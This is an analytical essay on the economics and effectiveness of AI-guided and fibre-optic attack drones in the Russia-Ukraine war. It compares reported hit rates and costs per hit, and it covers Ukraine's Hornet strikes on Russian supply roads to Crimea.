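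Even when the drone was close enough, the system would lock on only if the target was easy to distinguish from its background, according to a commander with the call sign Michael, who leads the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard. He said this in the *Forbes* article that Euromaidan Press summarised in March 2025. Finding targets was especially hard in summer, and soldiers in woodland were hard to track. Volkov also had trouble with trees, and his operators saw the software mistake puddles, which glint like metal, for vehicles.

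A drone can also switch its lock from the right object to the wrong one. Russia's Lancet, a larger attack drone, had an automatic lock-on mode before most Ukrainian FPV drones did. According to the Institute for the Study of War, combat footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. By March 2025 Russia seemed to have fixed the fault, and *Forbes* reported that crews used the mode in about a third of Lancet attacks.

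Fog, rain, snow and darkness all degrade the camera image. The effect of decoys is less clear. CSIS's study credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as obstacles that confuse both algorithms and operators. Software trained on one season's decoys may well recognize them better than a tired pilot does, then fail against a new design. That would fit the study's observation that developers constantly retrain their models on recent footage.

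Accounts of whether the drones can hit moving targets also conflict. The makers of the Kolibri and the VGI-9 both advertise hits on vehicles travelling at 80 km/h. Euromaidan Press' undated article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* includes the line that Ukraine's AI drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet", and the developer who called the technology raw also reported trouble with moving targets. The company's test car near Kyiv was moving, but along a dirt road in the open.

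Even a successful lock may produce a poor hit. CSIS's interviewees expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which is enough to strike a tank somewhere but doesn't guarantee hitting its weakest point. *Forbes* similarly noted that the software could not aim for the thin armour at the back of a Russian tank's turret, as skilled pilots do. Less precise hits can offset much of the saving from a higher hit rate. Suppose a pilot without guidance hits 20 percent of the time with a $400 drone and needs four hits to destroy a tank, for a total of $8,000. If a $100 guidance module doubles the hit rate but the tank now takes six hits to destroy because they are less precise, the total is $7,500. The cost per hit falls by more than a third, but the cost per tank falls by only about 6 percent.

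### Trials and combat results

The most impressive result covers only ten launches. They were the first by a front-line unit that had been sceptical of the TFL-1, and all of them hit, including some on targets in places the radio signal could not reach. The unit then ordered 30 more modules. Velhan does not say what the targets were or whether Russian jammers were on.

Ten hits in ten launches is good evidence that the module works, but it doesn't show that it works every time. If the true hit rate were 80 percent, ten straight hits would still happen about once in nine tries. Around 20 brigades were using the module by then, so one or two such runs would be expected by luck, and a perfect run is more likely than an average one to reach a journalist.

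The same summary includes a more sober result from the 412th Nemesis Brigade, which operates drones in south-eastern Ukraine. The brigade bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The larger problem is that nobody reported the same crews' hit rate without the module, against the same targets and in the same weeks. If that rate was 15 percent, the TFL-1 more than tripled it, but if it was 43 percent, like that of Jajcay's team, the module added very little.

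Developers claim much better results. At the launch of a drone with The Fourth Law's module built in, UNITED24 Media reported the chief executive's September 2025 claim that the module made strikes two to four times as effective and raised the drone's cost by about 10 percent. The companies then still expected the increase in successful strikes to appear the following month. *AI-based precision targeting assistance*, a product page from the rival vendor Abto Software, advertises a "field-proven" success rate of 80 to 90 percent without giving a number of attempts. In The Christian Science Monitor's 2024 story, the Ukrainian official who estimated the hit rates of ordinary pilots also predicted about 80 percent for AI-guided drones, before most units had any.

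CSIS's estimate of a 70 to 80 percent hit rate with guidance, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it, is more credible because people from several military organisations and companies agreed on it. But it comes from interviews, and one of the people CSIS interviewed was Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law. CSIS also says that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent by hand. Compared with them, guidance would multiply hits by 1.4 to 2.7, well below the three- to fourfold gain that CSIS reports.

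In Jajcay's log, ten of every 53 drones that reached their targets failed to explode, which is another reason for caution. If guided drones carried the same warheads, at most 81 percent would count as hits by his standard, even if every one arrived. A combat hit rate of 80 percent therefore requires either much more reliable warheads or a looser definition of a hit, such as arriving within the "reasonable radius".

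Increases in the hit rate of individual drones are also easy to misapply to a whole army. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* calculated that adding guidance to about half of Ukraine's drones, making each three or four times as likely to hit, would increase killing power at least twelvefold. But if half of the drones hit four times as often and the other half are unchanged, total hits rise to only 2.5 times the original number.

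Michael, the National Guard commander, disputed the comparison with human pilots. His unit had tested guidance "a couple of times" and found the results "quite inconclusive". He thought a skilled pilot with well-tuned equipment could reach the 80 percent that developers claimed for their software. His figure is as unsupported as theirs, and roughly double what Jajcay's team achieved. But Michael was a potential customer with no module to sell, and he thought guidance could be particularly useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, targets that contrast with their surroundings.

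His doubts date from an early stage. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, complained in the same article that machine vision was developing more slowly than his industry had expected. Six months later his company was selling a drone with the TFL-1 inside.

The best combat example is a single strike described to Reuters in November 2025 by a pilot with the call sign Mex, from Ukraine's 58th Brigade. His drone flew 20 kilometres and hit what appeared to be a Russian tank. Without the guidance system, he said, "we simply could not hit it". Reuters did not name the system. It may have been the TFL-1, because Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* quotes a 58th Brigade commander as saying that his pilots had used it since March 2025. His comments appeared in The Fourth Law's funding announcement and do not include a hit rate.

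Mex, the pilot, judged that guidance made a previously impossible strike possible, but one pilot's account can't show how many similar attempts failed. Industry figures quoted in the same Reuters story said that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

Reports from 2026 describe much wider use but give less evidence of results. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a claim by the British military broadcaster Forces News that guidance can make inexperienced pilots up to four times as effective. A fourfold gain would raise a new pilot's hit rate from 10 percent to 40 percent, slightly below what Jajcay's team achieved by hand, so the claim is compatible with Michael's view that skilled pilots gain little. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, July 2026) describes guidance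 as helpful on FPV drones and possibly decisive on mid-range strike drones. According to the January article in DroneXL, attack drones from a venture run by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, were hitting more than 70 percent of the time, though it is unclear how many launches that covers or who counted them.

None of these reports includes a log of attempts, and no one outside the units and companies involved has checked any of the hit rates. Continued orders are some evidence that the module is useful, since units would presumably stop ordering it if it weren't. But the government also rewards units for choosing it, by giving extra "e-points" to soldiers who use the version of Vyriy's drone with the TFL-1. They can exchange each point for about $242 of equipment. If the bonus were one point per successful strike, a unit that hit half the time would gain an average of about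 $121 of equipment per launch, which is more than the price of the module.

### What the module costs

The published prices don't quite agree. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that Vyriy's guided drone went on sale in September 2025 at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. If guidance added 10 percent, as the chief executive said, the drone alone would cost $407 and the module $41. That is below CSIS's lowest figure, though a large manufacturer may get a discount. DroneXL gives a price of around $70 for The Fourth Law's modules in October 2025. Velhan's statement that a $50 to $100 module costs less than a tenth as much as a typical FPV drone is true only if the drone costs more than $500 to $1,000. Such a module adds 12.5 to 25 percent to the price of a $400 drone.

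By July 2026 the Vyriy 15, a longer-range guided drone, was selling for about $500 (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*). Guidance has not made FPV drones expensive.

The table applies the break-even formula to a $400 drone. It uses the highest module price, $100, so it slightly understates the case for guidance. The last two rows use a starting rate of 40 percent, close to that of Jajcay's team.

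| Assumption | Hit rate without module | Hit rate with module | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of CSIS's interview figures | 15% | 75% | $2,670 | $670 | $1,600 |
| Maker's claim, fourfold gain | 20% | 80% | $2,000 | $625 | $1,200 |
| Maker's claim, twofold gain | 20% | 40% | $2,000 | $1,250 | $400 |
| Modest gain | 40% | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
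| No gain | 40% | 40% | $1,000 | $1,250 | $0 |

If the developers are even half right, the module pays for itself several times over, whether it costs $50 or $100. With a modest gain, a $100 module only breaks even, while a $50 one lowers the cost per hit from $1,000 to $900. With no gain, the module adds $125 to $250 to the cost of each hit.

Buying a module that doesn't work therefore wastes little money compared with what a working one could save. Fitting a useless $100 module to every drone would waste a fifth of an army's drone budget, while leaving out a module that doubled the hit rate from 20 percent would add $750 to the cost of each hit. This makes it reasonable to buy guidance on weak evidence, which may explain why Ukraine has done so. It also means outsiders can infer little from the purchases about how well the module works.

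If each attempt also uses $200 of crew time, a modest gain is worth $150 instead of $100, enough to cover the price of even the most expensive TFL-1. According to CSIS, operators learn the guided mode in less than a day, which may also reduce training costs, though they still have to fly the drone to the target area by hand.

### Why the starting hit rate matters so much

Whether a guidance module is worth its price depends partly on the crew's hit rate without it, so the same guided hit rate can justify a very expensive module or none at all. The next table shows the most a module could cost on a $400 drone without raising the cost per hit. It uses two hit rates for guided drones, the 50 percent that the Nemesis pilot reported and the 75 percent midpoint of CSIS's range.

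| Hit rate without module | Break-even price if guided drones hit 50% | Break-even price if guided drones hit 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (new pilots, Ukrainian official) | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| 20% (top of CSIS's unguided range) | $600 | $1,100 |
| 30% (bottom of the official's range for most units) | $267 | $600 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | $65 | $298 |
| 50% (top of the official's range) | $0 | $200 |

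At a guided rate of 75 percent, the module is worth buying in every row. At 50 percent, a $100 module is well worth buying for a new pilot, but for a team as good as Jajcay's it costs slightly more than it saves. A $50 module would just pay for itself with that team. On these figures, a commander with too few modules should give them to the weakest pilots first, unless the best crews also face the worst jamming.

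Jamming lowers the hit rate without guidance, and its effect depends on where in the flight it happens. In a simple model, crews hit 62 percent of the time when the enemy doesn't jam them, the rate for Jajcay's team excluding its jammed sorties. A jammed drone never hits without guidance, but hits half the time with it because the pilot has usually locked on before the link fails. If the enemy jams 10 percent of sorties, the guidance module is worth $36 on a $400 drone. Its value rises to $138 at 30 percent and $323 at 50 percent. A $50 module pays for itself once the enemy jams about 13 percent of sorties, and a $100 module at about 24 percent.

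That holds only if the jamming starts near the target. If Russian jammers along the front line cut the link before the pilot has found a target, the software saves far fewer drones. When Russia jams half of all sorties and guidance saves only one jammed drone in ten, the module's value drops from $323 to about $65. Heavier jamming can therefore raise or lower the value of terminal guidance, depending on where it starts, and a hit rate averaged over the whole front doesn't distinguish the two cases.

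This may be why the accounts disagree so sharply. The TFL-1 solves a problem for units that attack vehicles with their own jammers in open country, but units that lose their drones a few kilometres after launch, or hunt infantry in summer woodland, can seldom use it.

The formula doesn't help with a target like Mex's. If the hit rate without guidance really is zero, no number of ordinary drones will hit it, and the break-even price has no limit. The commander then only has to decide whether a hit is worth its full cost. A hit on a tank would be, even if nine in ten guided drones missed.

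## Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone gets past jamming without any AI, because its pilot can steer it until it hits. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

### How the cable works

The drone carries a spool of bare glass fibre, thinner than fishing line. The fibre transmits the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so the drone needs no antenna, radio receiver or video transmitter. Faults in the receiver or transmitter grounded the drones of Jajcay's team more often than any other problem.

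The video from a fibre-optic drone stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill or into a building, where a radio link would fade. The pilot can aim for a weak spot on a vehicle or call off the strike in the last second, which is impossible with a guided drone that has lost its link. The crew is also harder to find because it sends no radio signal. "You are operating in total radio silence," said Yas, who commands the drone battalion of the National Guard's Azov brigade, in an interview for *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025).

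A fibre-optic drone can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that Russia often uses its Knyaz Vandal drone this way. Ukrainian units were laying similar ambushes by September 2026, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Physical defences such as nets and shotguns still work against fibre-optic drones.

### Weight, range and broken cables

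A spool typically weighs more than a kilogram and shifts the drone's centre of gravity, so manufacturers had to rework the balance of weight, thrust and battery use. A longer cable adds weight, which can make the drone slower and less agile and leave less room for explosives (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*). The maker of the Ukrainian F5, a small drone, claims a payload of 1 kilogram and a range of 6 kilometres on fibre (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*).

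Ranges have still grown quickly.

| Date | Whose cable | Length or range |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Azov's drones | up to 15 km |
| May 2025 | Russian drones, according to Yas | up to 30 km |
| January 2026 | Most Ukrainian units | 15–25 km |
| January 2026 | Some Ukrainian teams | 40–50 km |
| September 2026 | Spools wound by a Russian soldier | 50 km |
| November 2026 | Chinese reels on sale in Russia | 70–100 km |

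The last two rows are less reliable as estimates of range. The 50-kilometre figure comes from Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, and a reel being on sale doesn't prove that a drone can carry it into combat. Any detour also uses up cable, which shortens the range.

The fibre breaks easily. A spool maker told Ukrainska Pravda that a single kink or an uneven winding ruins it, and in January 2026 soldiers were still reporting cables that failed to unwind properly. Yas said that clumsy flying can tear the fibre and that mishandling can set off the warhead. One Ukrainian crew had drones delivered under fire, in three or four vehicle runs, and found they were defective.

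Used cable stays on the ground. Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones* describes a video in which National Guard commander Oleksandr Pivnenko showed trees and fields covered in it. A soldier who finds a fresh cable could follow it back towards the crew that launched the drone, though this becomes harder as old cables pile up. A crew using radio also risks giving away its position.

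### How both armies took it up

Russia began flying FPV drones controlled through fibre-optic cables in spring 2024 and first used them on a large scale that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The Ukrainians there depended on one supply road, which Russia used the drones to watch and attack. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio, before withdrawing in March 2025. The videos Sutea uses to locate the drone strikes, which Russian bloggers posted, show a concentration in Kursk, but they can't separate the drones' effect from that of the rest of the Russian counter-attack.

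Ukraine followed slowly. In May 2025 fewer than 5 percent of Azov's drones used cables, because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. Many early suppliers had resold Chinese components that neither they nor the troops fully understood. Supply then rose sharply. The defence ministry's procurement agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 it had delivered more than 92 percent as many again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

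The National Guard's 70 percent is probably well above the average for Ukraine's forces. In January 2026 the analyst Serhii Melnyk put the share along the whole front at no more than 15 percent. Deliveries in early 2026 were about 86,000 a month or slightly more, which is 23 percent of the roughly 375,000 FPV drones that Ukrainian companies made each month in 2025. But units also buy their own. An officer in the Guard's Khartiia brigade said the state met at most a third of units' demand, so a force with money to spend could have a much higher share.

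In a May 2026 post quoted by 404 Media (2026), the Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko wrote that fibre-optic drones were still in use, but less than before because the cable had become so expensive.

Estimates for Russia vary as widely. A Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv told UNITED24 Media in autumn 2025 that 20 to 30 percent of Russian drones used cables, while a pilot who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda felt that the Russians had "almost completely switched to fibre optics". Each described what he saw from his own position. The maker of the Knyaz Vandal claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month. Russian forces have also flown a heavy fibre-optic drone called Provod ("wire") since the start of 2026, according to *New Russian Fiber-Optic Drone Becomes the Bane of Ukrainian Tanks* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

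Pivnenko wrote in Ukrinform in November 2026 that the National Guard's drones were hitting targets twice as often as before and destroying them more than four times as often. Those figures count hits over time, not hits per launch, so they can't show whether cables raised the hit rate. The Guard is not relying on cables alone, as RBC-Ukraine reported in October that the Guard would receive two drone models with AI navigation.

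### The price of fibre

The cable was cheap when both armies adopted it. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the price had risen from about $4 a kilometre in spring to almost $30 for high-quality fibre. Most of the increase probably came earlier than this suggests. Tech Trenches' *Silicon Valley Eats the War* (2026) reports that the price rose from $24 to $29 within two weeks in March for one Ukrainian company, and that front-line units were paying $50 by May. Zhluktenko's figures are consistent with this, since a 50-kilometre spool that once cost $300 had reached $2,500, or $50 a kilometre. In November a Chinese company was selling long reels in Russia for 300 yuan (about $45) a kilometre, so its 100-kilometre reel cost $4,515.

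The war and the construction of data centres are both pushing up demand for optical fibre. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expects drones to use 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026, 155 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 57 million kilometres in 2025, in line with the Kyiv Post's estimate of 50 to 60 million, which DroneXL (2026) cites. The research firm TrendForce puts total world demand in 2026 at 577 million kilometres, with data centres using 18 to 20 percent, according to Su (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. If the two firms count the same way, drones account for about a quarter of demand, more than data centres.

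TrendForce expects supply to stay tight until at least 2028, because it takes 18 to 24 months to expand production of the glass rods from which manufacturers draw fibre. Some manufacturers have switched from making ordinary telecoms fibre to making the bend-resistant type that drones and data centres use, but the big Chinese companies already have orders into early 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society.

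China has more than 60 percent of the world's fibre production capacity, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. Russia's only fibre plant, in Saransk, shut down after Ukrainian drones struck it in 2025, so both armies depend on Chinese suppliers. Russia is better placed because it buys centrally and in bulk, and gets its spools already wound. Ukraine buys through hundreds of companies and middlemen, and its manufacturers mostly wind their own spools on homemade machines. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* puts Russia's purchases at 37 million miles, or about 60 million kilometres, and cites a tenfold price increase reported by the Ukrainian company BlueBird Tech.

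Manufacturers that had signed fixed-price contracts risked missing deliveries when fibre prices jumped, so since late March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry has allowed contract prices to follow the cost of the cable. Some manufacturers are considering Starlink satellite terminals instead, which by May cost less than a 35-kilometre spool of fibre.

### Cost per hit

Yas estimated in May 2025 that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, while the hit rate for radio-controlled drones could fall to 30 percent. This is one commander's estimate, and at one point he describes the 50 percent as the chance of reaching the target. A drone with a 10-kilometre cable cost him about $1,200, or $2,400 per hit. A $500 radio-controlled drone with a 30 percent hit rate costs about $1,670 per hit. The fibre-optic drone was therefore cheaper per hit only if the radio-controlled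 drone's hit rate fell below about 21 percent.

Jajcay's log gives a second way to value a cable. If cables had saved every drone his team lost to jamming and radio interference, and those drones' warheads had failed as often as the others did, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 percent. That improvement would justify spending up to $350 more on a $500 drone, enough for about 12 kilometres of fibre at $30 a kilometre. But cables cause failures of their own, and at Yas's 50 percent hit rate the improvement would justify only $80. That buys less than 3 kilometres of fibre, though it would have bought 20 at the old price of $4 a kilometre.

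The next table assumes a $500 drone, fibre at $30 a kilometre and a 50 percent hit rate. The last two columns give the hit rate below which a rival drone costs more per hit than the fibre-optic drone. The guided drone costs $600 because it carries a $100 module.

| Cable length | Drone and fibre | Cost per hit | Cable is cheaper if radio-controlled drones hit less than | Cable is cheaper if guided drones hit less than |
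|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | $800 | $1,600 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 km | $1,100 | $2,200 | 23% | 27% |
| 30 km | $1,400 | $2,800 | 18% | 21% |
| 50 km | $2,000 | $4,000 | 13% | 15% |

These figures understate the cost of fibre-optic drones because they leave out the winding, the extra electronics and a stronger drone to carry the spool. Yas paid $1,200 when 10 kilometres of fibre cost roughly $40 to $60. Even so, at the 50 percent hit rate that the Nemesis brigade's pilot reported, a guided drone costs $1,200 per hit, compared with $2,200 for a drone on a 20-kilometre cable.

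Ordinary radio-controlled drones also compare better with fibre-optic ones than the cable's popularity suggests. Jajcay's team hit its target on 62 percent of unjammed sorties. At that rate, it would have had to lose more than 63 percent of its sorties to jamming before a 20-kilometre cable paid for itself, but it lost 31 percent.

But these are averages, and jamming is not spread evenly. A crew can fly radio-controlled drones where there is no jamming and save its fibre-optic drones for places where there is. In those places, radio-controlled drones may almost never hit, and a guided drone may lose its link before the pilot has found a target to lock onto. If only a fibre-optic drone can hit a $1 million vehicle, $2,200 per hit is cheap.

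Cost per hit also leaves out time. Suppose infantry are crossing open ground and a crew has time for two flights. The chance of at least one hit is 36 percent with radio-controlled drones that hit 20 percent of the time, and 75 percent with fibre-optic drones that hit 50 percent of the time. A commander with plenty of drones but little time would choose fibre-optic drones even if each hit cost more.

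### Where the cable wins and loses

Fibre-optic drones work best against targets within about 20 kilometres, in heavy jamming or over hilly ground, when enough trained pilots are available. They do not reduce the number of pilots needed, because each drone requires one from launch to impact. Terminal guidance barely reduces that number either, since it takes over only at the very end of the flight.

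Software that also flies the drone on the way to the target could save much more of the pilot's time. In August 2025, a source in the Russian defence industry, which makes the drones, told the state news agency TASS that AI let one operator control several FPV drones, switching between them while the others cruised, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Cables may not rule out such control entirely, since the Ukrainian company 3DTech has shown a system called Hydra for controlling a group of fibre-optic drones, according to RBC-Ukraine.

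Distance is a harder limit because every extra kilometre of fibre adds weight and, at late-2026 prices, $30 to $45 to the drone's cost. A guidance module costs the same whether the drone flies 10 kilometres or 200.

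## AI-guided strikes behind the front

At late-2026 prices, enough optical fibre to reach a truck 150 kilometres behind the front would cost about $4,500, and it would be too heavy for a small drone to lift. For about $5,000, Ukraine can buy a complete drone with that range, the Hornet, an American one-way attack drone with a styrofoam body and a wingspan of about 2 metres. Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, makes the Hornet (The Insider, *General AI*, 2026).

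A defence source told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, and about $50 million in total at $5,000 each. Most of the published strikes are in occupied Ukraine, although Janes describes the targets as inside Russia.

### Keeping contact at long range

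Ukrainians call this kind of attack a "middle strike". According to Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, it covers targets from about 35 kilometres behind the front, where FPV drones run out of range, to about 300 kilometres. Fibre-optic drones reach only the near edge of that zone.

Both jamming and the curve of the Earth limit ordinary radio links. Video signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a drone flying at 200 metres drops below the horizon of a ground antenna after roughly 58 kilometres, and one flying at 50 metres does so after about 29. Hornets mostly fly below 200 metres, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026).

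Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment pairs each of its older mid-range drones, the Ram-2X and the Bulava, with a reconnaissance drone that spots targets and relays the radio signal. The Hornet instead uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's Azov corps had the idea of fitting the terminal, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent (*How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics*, 2026). A Starlink antenna points at the sky, which makes it harder for a jammer on the ground to drown out the signal.

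Satellite control does not require AI. The 422nd's pilots fly the Zozulia, a much heavier drone, over satellite internet from control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine. Operators also use Starlink to control Ukraine's FP-2, which has a 105-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 200 kilometres, according to The Insider's *Ukraine’s “middle strike”*.

### What the Hornet's software does

The Hornet's software can fly the drone along a route without a constant link to the operator, mark possible targets on the operator's screen, and steer the drone into the one the operator picks. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of a crew from the Omega special forces unit using it. The operator confirmed a military target and placed a cursor over the vehicle, and the software then steered the drone into it, even if the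 driver sped up or swerved.

Shumlianskyi, drawing on Russian examinations of wreckage, reports that the cameras can lock on to a target from an average of 300 to 500 metres. A Hornet diving at 200 km/h covers that distance in five to nine seconds, after a flight that can last more than an hour. The lock matters because the Starlink link can drop during a steep dive or a sharp turn, as the soldier Dimko Zhluktenko told Business Insider in an interview summarised by 24 Kanal. Without the lock, the drone could miss if the pilot lost the picture just as the truck moved.

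The automatic dive can still miss. Shumlianskyi describes cases in which it did not account for small obstacles or could not turn tightly enough. Janes' source said that most, but not all, Hornet strikes used AI guidance.

### The campaign against Russian supply roads

The main target was the R-280, a 700-kilometre coastal road from Rostov-on-Don in Russia to Crimea. Russia has barred fuel and other hazardous cargo from the Kerch bridge since Ukraine attacked it in 2022, so the road supplies both the Crimean garrison and the southern front.

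ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, counted 361 Ukrainian attacks along this corridor in the first half of 2026. ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026) describes how the targets changed. In January and February, Ukraine made 20 to 25 attacks a month, mostly on radars, air defences and depots. Attacks on trucks, fuel tankers and convoys then rose from 11 in March to 30 in April. In June, Ukraine added bridges and railways to its targets, and hit the crossings at Henichesk on three days.

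The strikes also reached further. In early May, videos showed drones hitting fuel tankers more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and later that month Russian officials and bloggers reported attacks at over 160 kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry set aside 5 billion hryvnias ($113 million) for the units best at such strikes, enough to buy about 22,600 Hornets. On 30 October, Hornets destroyed an Mi-8 helicopter in Luhansk region, according to *HORNET Drones of 3rd Assault Brigade Destroyed Russian Mi-8 Helicopter* (Safronov, 2026).

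Independent analysts have confirmed many of the strikes by matching the landscape in videos to places on a map, but their totals differ widely. RBC-Ukraine reports a count by the French analyst Clément Molin that is much higher than the one NDTV attributes jointly to Molin, the volunteer group GeoConfirmed and CNN.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tochnyi, an open-source group | April 2026 | Strikes on supply vehicles | 55 |
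| Tochnyi | May 2026 | Strikes on supply vehicles | 130 |
| Molin, GeoConfirmed and CNN | From early May | Strikes on fuel tankers, trucks and other vehicles | about 150 |
| Molin | 1 May into June | Strikes on trucks and transport vehicles | at least 500 |
| Intelligence sources of a Kyiv think tank | By late May | Trucks hit | 125, over 80 of them destroyed |

The growth from April to May is probably real, since the same group counted both months in the same way. The totals are minimums, because analysts can only locate strikes that someone films and posts. Analysts also can't calculate a hit rate from them. They have documented hundreds of hits on vehicles, while Ukraine launched thousands of Hornets. Most of the drones may have missed, or crews may have kept most of their videos private or attacked other targets.

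### A drone against a truck

None of these sources gives the price of a Russian truck, so the calculation below assumes $60,000. It uses $5,000 for the price of a Hornet, although Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives $6,000. The think tank's figures suggest that about 64 percent of hits destroy the truck.

The hit rate is the weakest input. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026), the Nemesis brigade reported that one in three of its mid-range sorties hit, but the article is about strikes on air defences. In January, DroneXL put the rate for Schmidt's attack drones above 70 percent. The last column shows the cost-exchange ratio, with Ukraine's cost first.

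| Hit rate | Cost per hit | Cost per truck destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $78,000 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 20% | $25,000 | $39,000 | 0.65 to 1 |
| 33% | $15,000 | $23,000 | 0.39 to 1 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $16,000 | 0.26 to 1 |
| 70% | $7,100 | $11,000 | 0.19 to 1 |

Ukraine destroys more value than it spends if more than 13 percent of its Hornets hit trucks, even empty ones. If each Hornet actually cost $10,000, the threshold would be 26 percent.

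Crews probably cost about as much as the drones. ACLED cites reports that about ten Ukrainian drone units, with 5,000 to 8,000 people in all, attack the supply network. At $100 per person per day, they would cost $500,000 to $800,000 a day, against about $550,000 for 110 Hornets. Including the full crew cost would roughly double the Hornets' cost per truck, to between $45,000 and $58,000 at a one-in-three hit rate. That is an overestimate because the same units fly other drones too, but the margin is much thinner than the drone's price suggests.

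Guidance software is easy to justify on a drone this expensive. If a $5,000 drone hits a third of the time, a $100 module pays for itself by raising the hit rate to 34 percent, and a $1,000 computer by raising it to 40 percent. Perennial Autonomy has not published the price of its software, but it would have to be very high for a piloted version to be the better buy.

### The cost of delay

Destroyed trucks may be the smaller part of the damage. Molin, who is sympathetic to Ukraine, estimated that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads, according to *AI drones* (Events in Ukraine, 2026). The same newsletter cites the Ukrainian outlet Strana, which thought that Ukraine or Russia would need dozens or even hundreds of times as many strikes to change much at the front.

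Even a low hit rate adds up over repeated trips, though. If the risk is 2 percent per trip, a driver who makes 30 trips has a 45 percent chance of being hit at least once. Russia responded by closing the R-280 to military traffic, adding convoy escorts and restricting when vehicles could move, all of which slow deliveries.

Suppose 500 Russian trucks each make one delivery a day, and drones hit ten of them, or 2 percent. At a one-in-three hit rate, this takes 30 drones costing $150,000 and destroys about $384,000 worth of trucks. Now suppose that detours and waiting for escorts stretch each round trip from a day to a day and a half. Deliveries fall from 500 loads a day to 333, so Russia loses 167 loads a day to delay, compared with ten to drone hits. Restoring the flow would take another 250 trucks, costing $15 million.

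Destroying supplies in transit affects the fighting only if the troops needed them. The former drone operator Dmytro Putiata told the Kyiv Independent that an earlier round of strikes led some Russian units to cut their diesel use by up to 20 percent and to move depots back, in some cases into Russia. By late May, filling stations in Sevastopol had run out of petrol, and drivers were queuing for fuel in Melitopol and Mariupol. In August, OPB's *By sky and sea, Ukraine's drone strikes challenge Russia's grip on Crimea* (2026) described power cuts and fuel shortages across Crimea. Ukraine was also attacking refineries, ships and power supplies by then, so the shortages can't all be attributed to strikes on trucks. These were also civilian shortages, which are weaker evidence that the army ran short.

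Results were most visible in the south, according to The Star's *From front lines to middle ground* (2026). Russia depends there on one coastal corridor and a few crossings into Crimea, which made the road unusually vulnerable. The same drones would probably achieve less against an army with many parallel roads.

### Russian countermeasures

Russian bloggers complained that jamming did not work against the Hornet. Some Russian units have painted their vehicles in black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software. A Hornet operator with the call sign Malina told Okunev that the Russians "should definitely keep doing it". This implies that the paint does not work, but an operator would be unlikely to admit it if it did.

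Russia would need 2,100 soldiers to post a five-person team every 5 kilometres along the R-280 in three shifts. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that patrols or nets along whole routes would be extremely costly. Shumlianskyi cites Russian estimates that nets don't stop the Hornet and that the best answer is an interceptor drone.

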